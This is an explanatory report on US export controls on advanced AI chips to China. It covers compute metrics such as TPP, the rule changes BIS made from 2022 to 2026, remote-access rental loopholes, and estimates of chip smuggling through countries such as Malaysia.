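# Should the US make its AI chip rules stricter to keep the most powerful AI from China?

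## AI chips, computing power and how US export controls work

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. AI chips, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia, are processors built to train and run artificial intelligence models. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a license for such sales. BIS has changed the rules several times since, most recently in November 2026. Their stated purpose is national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) argued that models trained on these chips can improve the design of nuclear, chemical and conventional weapons and make military planning faster and more accurate.

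Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. Some buy them from smugglers, who move the chips into China without a license. Others rent remote access to chips in data centers in third countries, such as Malaysia. Supporters of stricter rules want the US to close both routes. Opponents say such rules harm the US economy and do little for its security.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. During training, a developer runs large amounts of text or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes much the same arithmetic without the adjustments. In both cases, nearly all of the arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third.

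Most of these steps do not depend on one another, so a processor can do many of them at the same time. An ordinary computer's central processor handles only a few at once, while an AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units working side by side. *Compute Forecast*, one of the AI 2027 forecasts about the near future of AI, gives this as the reason AI chips are so much more effective at such work.

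One chip is still far too slow to train a strong model. A very large training run takes roughly 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform at most 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it would need about 1,600 years. Twenty thousand H100s would need about a month at that rate, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at their theoretical peak.

Memory sets a second limit. An H100 carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that every leading AI chip needs. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes, so it takes thirteen H100s just to hold it. Training requires several times more space for intermediate results. The chips must therefore exchange data constantly, and the cables and switches between them matter almost as much as the chips. Nvidia sells most of its newer Blackwell chips in racks that join 72 of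 them, and a data center links many of these racks into one cluster. Running a popular model also takes many chips, because millions of people may use it in the same hour.

"Compute" is the usual word for the amount of computing power available for all this.

### How to measure compute

US export rules measure the power of a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as follows:

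TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Longer numbers are more precise but take more work. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

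For the H100, the 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations on the datasheet correspond to 989.5 MacTOPS:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 thus has a TPP of about 15,800. Multiplying by the bit length keeps the score from depending on which kind of arithmetic the maker advertises. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800.

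In 2023, BIS made a TPP of 4,800 the main threshold for its most restricted class of chips. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. Because buyers could get around a limit on single chips by buying a larger number of weaker ones, BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A data-center chip with a TPP of only 1,600 falls into the same class if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100's density is about 19.4. BIS also applies TPP to whole data centers, with a threshold of 12,000,000 in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

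Researchers who compare countries or companies tend to use another unit, the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing power. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems counts as 2.53. A data center with 1,000 of each chip would have roughly 3,190 H100-equivalents.

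H100-equivalents don't account for differences in memory, networking or software. Nvidia's H200, for example, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though it has 141 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80, which makes it more useful for many jobs.

By early 2026, the world's AI chips amounted to more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had access to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Anthropic probably had over a million. Both developers rent virtually all of these chips from cloud companies, so a Chinese company that rents its compute is doing the same as the leading American ones.

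### Who makes the chips, and why US law reaches them

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Google, Amazon and AMD sell or use their own designs, as do Huawei and Cambricon in China. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. TSMC also makes Google's chips. A finished chip can travel from Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States.

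Under the *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), US export controls apply to a chip made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. For advanced AI chips, the rules now apply regardless of the destination country. BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

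### How an export control works

Most US exports don't need a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls*, whether an export needs a license depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so the controls still apply when the chips are shipped inside a server. The exporter then checks the number against the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. This group includes China, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. Macau is not in the group, but the chip rules treat it the same way.

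A sale to a country outside D:5 may still need a license because of the buyer. BIS publishes the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which nobody may ship controlled goods without a license, but a listed company can get around it by setting up a new company under another name. The chip rules also treat a buyer as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the chips go. BIS extended its controls to such buyers in 2023, after reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance telling exporters to keep applying for licenses for these sales.

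The intended use can also trigger the requirement, for example if the exporter knows the chips will go into a Chinese supercomputer. Anyone who later ships the chips to another country, or hands them to a new owner in the same country, has to go through the same checks.

Suppose a company in Osaka orders 1,000 H100s. Japan is a close US ally, so the destination alone would not require a license. If the company's parent is in Beijing, the seller needs a license under the headquarters test. If the company is Japanese-owned but rents a Beijing firm remote access to the chips, the case is harder because no chip goes to a Chinese buyer. A control on shipments can cover this arrangement only by regulating how the chips are used, and BIS took this approach in November 2026.

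An export that requires a license can still be approved. BIS reviews each application with other government departments, and the decision depends largely on the review policy they apply. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they are expected to refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. License exceptions let a shipment go ahead without a license if it meets set conditions, such as advance notice to BIS.

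The government can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing which chips it covers. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. The following January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so sellers still had to apply for a license but had a better chance of approval.

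### The case for stricter rules and the case against

The argument for stricter rules has five premises:

1. Compute matters for the strongest AI. A developer with much less of it than its rivals cannot build models as strong as theirs, or cannot run them for as many users.
2. China cannot make enough AI chips of its own to meet its developers' needs.
3. Third countries supply a large share of the compute that Chinese companies use, through smuggling and through rental.
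4. Stricter US rules can close those routes, or at least make them much smaller.
5. The security that the US gains is worth more than what the rules cost.

If all five hold, the US should make its rules stricter.

FDD Action, an advocacy group that lobbies Congress on national security, makes a large part of this case. Its *Secure Line Readout* (2026) quotes the China analyst Craig Singleton saying "compute is power" and describes the smuggling networks and shell companies that bring chips to China. Sources that take no side also support individual premises. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) calls compute critical to developing and deploying AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists computing supplied by third parties among the options that remained open to China.

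The opposing argument answers each premise in turn:

1. Compute matters less than it seems. Developers who are short of it can make up much of the difference with better algorithms and with what they learn from other companies' models.
2. China can build up its own chip industry, and US restrictions speed this up, because they hand Chinese chipmakers the customers that Nvidia loses.
3. The share that comes through third countries is uncertain, and most buyers there have nothing to do with China, so broad rules fall mainly on lawful trade.
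4. Stricter rules shift the routes and do not close them. Smugglers move to another country, and customers turn to suppliers outside the reach of US law.
5. The rules cost American companies sales and strain relations with other countries, while a larger lead over China would not make the US much safer.

On this view the US should leave its rules as they are or relax them.

Businesses raised several of these points soon after the first rule of 2022. In comments published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a member of Congress passed on a warning that the rule would damage American industry and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Another commenter expected small firms that could not follow the rule's details to refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage only American companies, and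 that it meant to keep its own as narrow as security allowed.

The two sides often use the same facts. FDD Action reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacks technical staff and that many companies can treat its fines as a cost of doing business. The group wants Congress to fix these gaps, but an opponent of stricter rules could see them as a sign that further rules would fail too. Both sides can also cite the Congressional Research Service's observation that earlier sales to China brought American firms revenue and helped China develop some competitive capabilities of its own.

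Many of those arguing about the rules have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales when the rules tighten. Epoch AI estimates that the special versions of its chips for China made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI chip sales in the periods when it could legally export them. Cloud companies earn money by renting out chips in third countries. OpenAI and Anthropic stand to gain if their Chinese competitors run short of compute.

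## The ways a chip rule can be made stricter, and what was tried before November 2026

A government can make a chip rule stricter in at least six ways, and it can tighten one while it relaxes another.

| Way of tightening | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lower performance threshold | Weaker chips need a license | October 2023: chips with slower connections lose their exemption |
| More destinations | Sales to more countries need a license | January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule covers the whole world |
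| Wider ownership test | More buyers count as Chinese or as listed companies | October 2023: the headquarters test |
| Limits on use | Otherwise lawful sales need a license for certain purposes | October 2022: supercomputers in China |
| Harsher license review | Fewer applications succeed | October 2022: presumption of denial, relaxed for some chips in January 2026 |
| More enforcement | Breaking the existing rules becomes riskier | October 2023 and December 2024: new warning signs that sellers must check |

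Each type of chip rule has a weakness. A manufacturer can design a chip just under a performance threshold, and a buyer in an unrestricted country can ship chips on to a restricted one. An ownership test misses a company that hides its owner, and a limit on use depends on what the seller knows about the customer. BIS ran into most of these problems between 2022 and 2026.

### October 2022: the first thresholds

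Before 2022, US policy was to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. President Biden's national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, announced the end of this "sliding scale" in September 2022. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he argued that advanced chips were so fundamental that the US must "maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also cited the restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's military over time.

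By then the government had written to Nvidia and AMD to restrict their sales to China. The letters caused confusion when they became public at the start of September, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The full rule followed on October 7.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified its chip controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for its military and for tracking its own citizens. BIS said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion," which removes barriers between civilian research and the armed forces, made it harder to tell what a product would be used for. If so, a control on military buyers alone would miss many of the uses that worried BIS. BIS therefore required a license for every sale of the chips to China, with a presumption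 of denial. It also restricted the supply of parts for Chinese supercomputers, whoever owned them.

A chip fell under the new control only if it met two conditions:

- its processing performance, calculated much as TPP is today, was 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more

Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, scored 4,992, and its connections reached exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Officials expected chips with slower connections to be much less useful for training large models.

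Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. They had the same processing performance as the A100 and H100, but Nvidia cut their connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second. Because the new chips did not meet the second condition, Nvidia could sell them in China without a license.

### October 2023: fewer loopholes, more countries

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that some chips outside its rule could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. It dropped the condition on connection speed, so a data-center chip could be restricted for its processing performance alone. The change covered the A800 and H800.

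BIS also created a second, less restricted class for weaker data-center chips. A chip belongs to it if it meets either of these descriptions:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 but below 4,800, and a performance density of at least 1.6 but below 5.92
- a TPP of at least 1,600, and a performance density of at least 3.2 but below 5.92

A seller could ship these chips to China without a license if it notified BIS first and BIS raised no objection within 25 days. The same procedure applied to a small number of high-end gaming chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

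To stop chips from reaching China through third countries, BIS also used the new rule to extend the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list. Most buyers in the listed countries could expect approval, and the requirement mainly let BIS review sales before they happened.

For Chinese-owned buyers, BIS applied the headquarters test worldwide because it feared that Chinese companies would set up data centers abroad and train their models there.

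BIS also tried to make the rules easier to enforce. It published five new "red flags," warning signs that oblige a seller to ask more questions before going ahead. One was for chip factories. If a customer based in China orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the factory should assume the chip probably needs a license, unless it can establish otherwise. A factory can check the transistor count and memory from the design without knowing what the chip will do.

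Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the new limits. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and its performance density is about 2.9. These figures are just under the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2, so the H20 fell outside even the less restricted class.

However, the H20 can read from its memory faster than the H100, at 4,000 gigabytes per second compared with about 3,350. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again and again, and its arithmetic units are often idle during these reads. For this kind of work, an H20 can match or beat an H100 despite having less than a sixth of its TPP. BIS had measured chips by their calculation speed without counting how fast they read from memory.

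### December 2024: memory

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* introduced a license requirement for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold to China as a component. The requirement applied to memory made abroad with American technology, which mattered because two of the three main producers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

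This time the controls targeted China's own chip industry. BIS wrote that Chinese leaders had sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades, and that China was responding to the earlier controls by building new factories and funding domestic equipment makers. Without imported HBM, Chinese companies would have to make it themselves or rely on their stockpiles.

The control covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only when it was sold separately. HBM built into an AI chip was subject to the rules for that chip, so Nvidia could keep selling its H20 chip in China, even though each one contained 96 gigabytes of HBM.

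BIS combined the memory control with new limits on chipmaking equipment, eight more red flags and about 140 additions to the Entity List. It conceded that narrowly targeted controls tend to be more complex than broad ones, and its next rule was much broader.

### January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). For the first time, BIS also controlled the parameters of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

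The rule divided the world into three tiers:

1. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could buy chips with few limits.
2. Most other countries could buy limited amounts.
3. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo remained largely cut off.

BIS set a general cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, for each country in the middle tier. There were two main ways to get chips outside the cap.

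A license exception covered small orders, allowing each buyer to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The buyer had to certify that it would follow the conditions, and the seller had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Expands*, a summary on JD Supra.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two kinds of trusted-buyer approval that large data center operators could apply for. Companies from the US and certain allied countries could get a single "universal" approval to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Others could get a "national" approval for specified locations. A company with universal approval could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier and no more than 7% in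 any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of that power in the United States.

Officials hoped the caps would limit how much compute could leak to China through third countries, even if BIS missed a particular smuggler or front company. They also hoped the approvals would keep the largest AI data centers in the US and allied countries, and give other governments a reason to adopt American security standards.

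The rule quickly drew objections. The European Commission protested that the US was treating parts of a single market differently, because only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland complained about its place in the middle tier, which it shared with Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, warned that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft, which builds data centers in many of these countries, argued that the caps would drive customers toward Chinese suppliers. Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors would have had less compute, supported the rule and wanted the exception for small orders to be narrower.

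On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The same week, President Trump was in the Gulf to promote AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both middle-tier countries.

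The caps never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have worked. Smugglers would probably have used the exception for 1,700 H100s by splitting their purchases among many small buyers, which is why Anthropic wanted the exception narrowed. But unlike all the earlier controls, a cap does not depend on identifying the real buyer of every chip.

Abandoning the Diffusion Rule also left it unclear whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, still needed a license for the most powerful chips, because BIS had moved the headquarters test for those chips into the rule's new worldwide license requirement. Quartz (2026) reported that this uncertainty led to new guidance a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that such a subsidiary did still need a license, because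 the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule. Legitimate data centers could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. The Diffusion Rule was still on the books at that point, and its formal repeal came later.

### 2025: the H20, the Affiliates Rule and trade talks

The Trump administration tightened some controls while loosening others. In April 2025, a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it told Nvidia by letter that the company now needed a license to export the H20 to China. Such a letter lets BIS restrict a particular product without rewriting the general thresholds. The requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory speed or its connection speed, the two measures that the 2023 thresholds had left out. Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about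 $4.5 billion.

By July the administration had changed course. Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also said the sales were part of a trade agreement in which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers need for products from cars to weapons.

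In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. They also asked how a payment could make a dangerous sale safe. Supporters answered the second objection by saying that if China would otherwise buy from Huawei, the US might as well earn something from the sale. That argument depends on whether Huawei could have made enough chips for China.

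A similar reversal followed in the fall. On September 29, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, so that the listed companies could no longer buy through such subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule on November 10, after President Trump and President Xi Jinping held talks in South Korea. In return, China suspended the rare earth restrictions it had announced in October, as the law firm Blank Rome describes in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Under the Federal Register notice (2025), the suspension would last until November 9, 2026.

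In both cases, US officials gave up a control because China had something the US needed. They did not argue that the security risk had disappeared. A rule that is strict on paper may therefore not last if China can hurt the US for keeping it.

### January 2026: licenses for the H200

Allowing sales of the H200 to China was a bigger step than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and it reads from memory at 4,800 gigabytes per second. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, he set the government's share at 25% and excluded the newer Blackwell chips.

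BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026, this time counting memory speed as well as processing performance. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, but a Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems, at about 40,000, does not.

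To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial, the seller has to meet a series of conditions:

- **Volume:** Total exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- **American supply:** The exports may not delay any American order or take up factory capacity needed for American customers.
- **Customers:** The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user or a company on the Entity List. It must check its own customers so that no such user can rent the chips.
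- **Remote users:** The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory in the United States must check a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.

The volume cap counts all shipments since the product first went on sale to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the US by the time it applied, it could export up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would have less than a third of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but there would be far more of them than any smuggler is likely to move in one operation. The cap also does not shrink when American customers switch to newer chips.

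Testing also brings chips into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% through a tariff. The relaxed review applies only to exports from the US, and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter the US first.

The customer checks are probably the weakest condition. BIS can count shipments and a laboratory can measure a chip, but once the chips are in China, BIS depends largely on what the buyer tells the seller. If military-civil fusion makes it hard to separate civilian from military users, as BIS argued in 2022, a certificate from a Chinese data center will not make it much easier.

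BIS justified the change by citing the need to preserve American technological superiority and the security benefits of leading in AI. In practice, the change was close to the approach Sullivan had rejected in 2022. The US would keep its latest generation of chips to itself and let China buy limited amounts of the previous one.

### What a Chinese company could still rent

The relaxed review covered only buyers located in China and Macau. A Chinese company could apply for H200s to use in a Shanghai data center and have its application judged on the merits. If it wanted them for a data center in Kuala Lumpur, it still faced a presumption of denial.

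But the company could instead rent chips in Kuala Lumpur from a Malaysian or American operator, which needed no license to buy them. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how a Chinese company could rent time on a processor that it could not legally buy. It could even rent Blackwell chips, which BIS would not let Nvidia sell to China under the relaxed review.

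A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to rented computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in October 2023 that it shared the concern, and asked cloud companies how they could recognize a customer who was training a large model with dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, it warned providers that they might need a license if they knew that a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained lawful.

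Under the January 2026 rule, a data center in China that received H200s under a license had to disclose its Chinese remote users to the US government, while a data center in Malaysia with more powerful chips did not. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the US would bring its rules on remote access closer to those on physical shipments.

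## Smuggling of restricted chips through third countries

Smuggling restricted chips into China is illegal, unlike renting them in other countries, which was mostly lawful until November 2026. US prosecutors have charged several people with smuggling, and Nvidia's chief executive now accepts that it happens. The number of chips smuggled is much less certain.

### What counts as smuggling

Lawful resale can look like smuggling at first. Until BIS tightened its rules in November 2026, a Malaysian company with spare H100s could sell them to another Malaysian company without a license if the buyer was not Chinese-owned and the seller had no reason to think the chips would go on to China. Such a sale becomes part of a smuggling scheme only if someone then takes the chips into China. If a Chinese company instead rents chips abroad, the chips stay in the data center and only data crosses the border.

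An unlicensed sale that violates the headquarters test is illegal too, but it is not smuggling if the chips stay outside China.

Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Dealers there can advertise openly, and importers have little reason to hide servers from Chinese customs. Researchers rely on both facts when they estimate how many restricted chips reach China.

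### How a typical scheme works

The large cases have a common pattern:

1. A little-known company in a country such as Thailand or Malaysia orders servers that contain restricted chips.
2. It tells the seller that it will use them in its own data center.
3. It passes the servers to brokers, who may sell them on several times.
4. Someone ships them to mainland China or Hong Kong under a false customs description.
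5. A dealer in China delivers them to the company that wanted them.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who helped produce an earlier estimate of chip smuggling, writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that in most cases the buyer has no clear business use for so many chips but gets them anyway. A seller could often notice this with simple arithmetic. For example, the servers that one Bangkok company reportedly bought would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

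A long chain of resellers makes it hard to establish who knew what. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, traced restricted chips reportedly found in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia. It said it did not know how they reached China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taiwan's Gigabyte tracks down banned Nvidia chips to Malaysian customer*. Inspections do not always help either. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker, even though the order's size had prompted Nvidia staff to make an on-site visit.

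Customs officers sometimes catch the servers as they leave a third country. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers worth roughly $13 million (S$16.7 million) at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The shipping documents described them as computer components. In October, Malaysia intercepted another $12.2 million of servers, declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia. Malaysia has required a permit for such exports since 2025, so an honest description would have drawn attention to them.

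### The main cases

The largest prosecution concerns Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged its co-founder Wally Liaw over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Grunewald identifies OBON as the Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion or more of servers.

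The $2.5 billion is the value of what the front company bought, but prosecutors are less precise about how much of that went on to China. Epoch AI found that the indictment gives a figure only for April and May 2025, when $510 million of servers allegedly arrived there. The indictment also alleges that brokers diverted most of the servers to China, because the front company had no capacity to store or use so many.

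In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty. Aperia was one of the first companies in Southeast Asia that Nvidia approved as an official cloud partner. Epoch AI estimates that the case involves about 10,000 H100s, worth $250 million.

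Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, rents restricted Nvidia servers in China, according to Chinese financing filings that Grunewald describes. The filings list a drone distributor as the servers' owner and trace its purchase to a company owned by an online liquor retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are accurate, even a leading Chinese developer gets some of its compute through companies with no obvious connection to AI.

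Two Chinese firms also installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling, which it denies. The largest single allegation is also about her. Grunewald reports that two people who know her say she helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, through which Chinese companies brought in about 240,000 restricted chips. That claim has much weaker support than the Super Micro case, where one participant has admitted guilt.

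### Estimating the total from known cases

Because known cases leave out undetected smuggling, Epoch AI estimates total smuggling in two ways, from chips that leave the legal market and from chips for sale in China.

The calculation for chips leaving the legal market is roughly:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that anyone detects

Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025 adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate and that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of smuggling. Those two assumptions alone would put the total at about 900,000, but Epoch AI's median estimate is 530,000 because it also allows for some chips in particular cases never having reached China.

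For the market inside China, the calculation is:

smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of smuggled chips that dealers handle

The number of dealers comes largely from journalists. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers online and The New York Times found nearly 100. Sales per dealer are much less certain, and Epoch AI's estimates range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers sold 1,500 chips each and handled 82% of the trade, smugglers would have brought in about 137,000 chips in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 700,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined, with larger sales in 2025.

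Combining the two, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the compute in China, the bottom of the range about a fifth, and the top more than half. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI compares its results with two earlier estimates, one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one by the newsletter ChinaTalk. All figures are medians in H100-equivalents:

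| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its ranges for dealers and their sales in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three estimates.

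The detection rate is an even weaker point. Nobody has measured it for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud and considered rates from 10% to 80%. The result changes eightfold across that range.

Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), also make up almost 90% of the alleged total. Nvidia has since said that it located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. If that is true, only half of the Super Micro servers reached China, and every other allegation is correct but no further smuggling took place, the total would be about 100,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of China's compute.

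The total is very likely higher than that. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips reached China between April and July 2025 alone, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these chips may have come from the Super Micro scheme, but small dealers were also selling chips from other manufacturers' servers. The authorities are unlikely to have found nearly every supplier to a market with dozens of sellers operating openly.

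### Estimating the total from trade data

Customs records can help detect smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, both countries should record it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

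Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because an exporter who calls a server a "computer component" keeps it out of Malaysia's figures for servers, while the Chinese buyer can still declare it as a server. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 180,000 H100-equivalents, well within Epoch AI's estimate for all routes.

The gap also has innocent explanations. Customs codes don't separate AI servers from ordinary ones, which need no license. China also tends to record where goods were made, while the exporting country records where it ships them. If a factory in Malaysia builds an ordinary server and sends it to China through Singapore, China may count an import from Malaysia while Malaysia counts an export to Singapore, which widens the gap.

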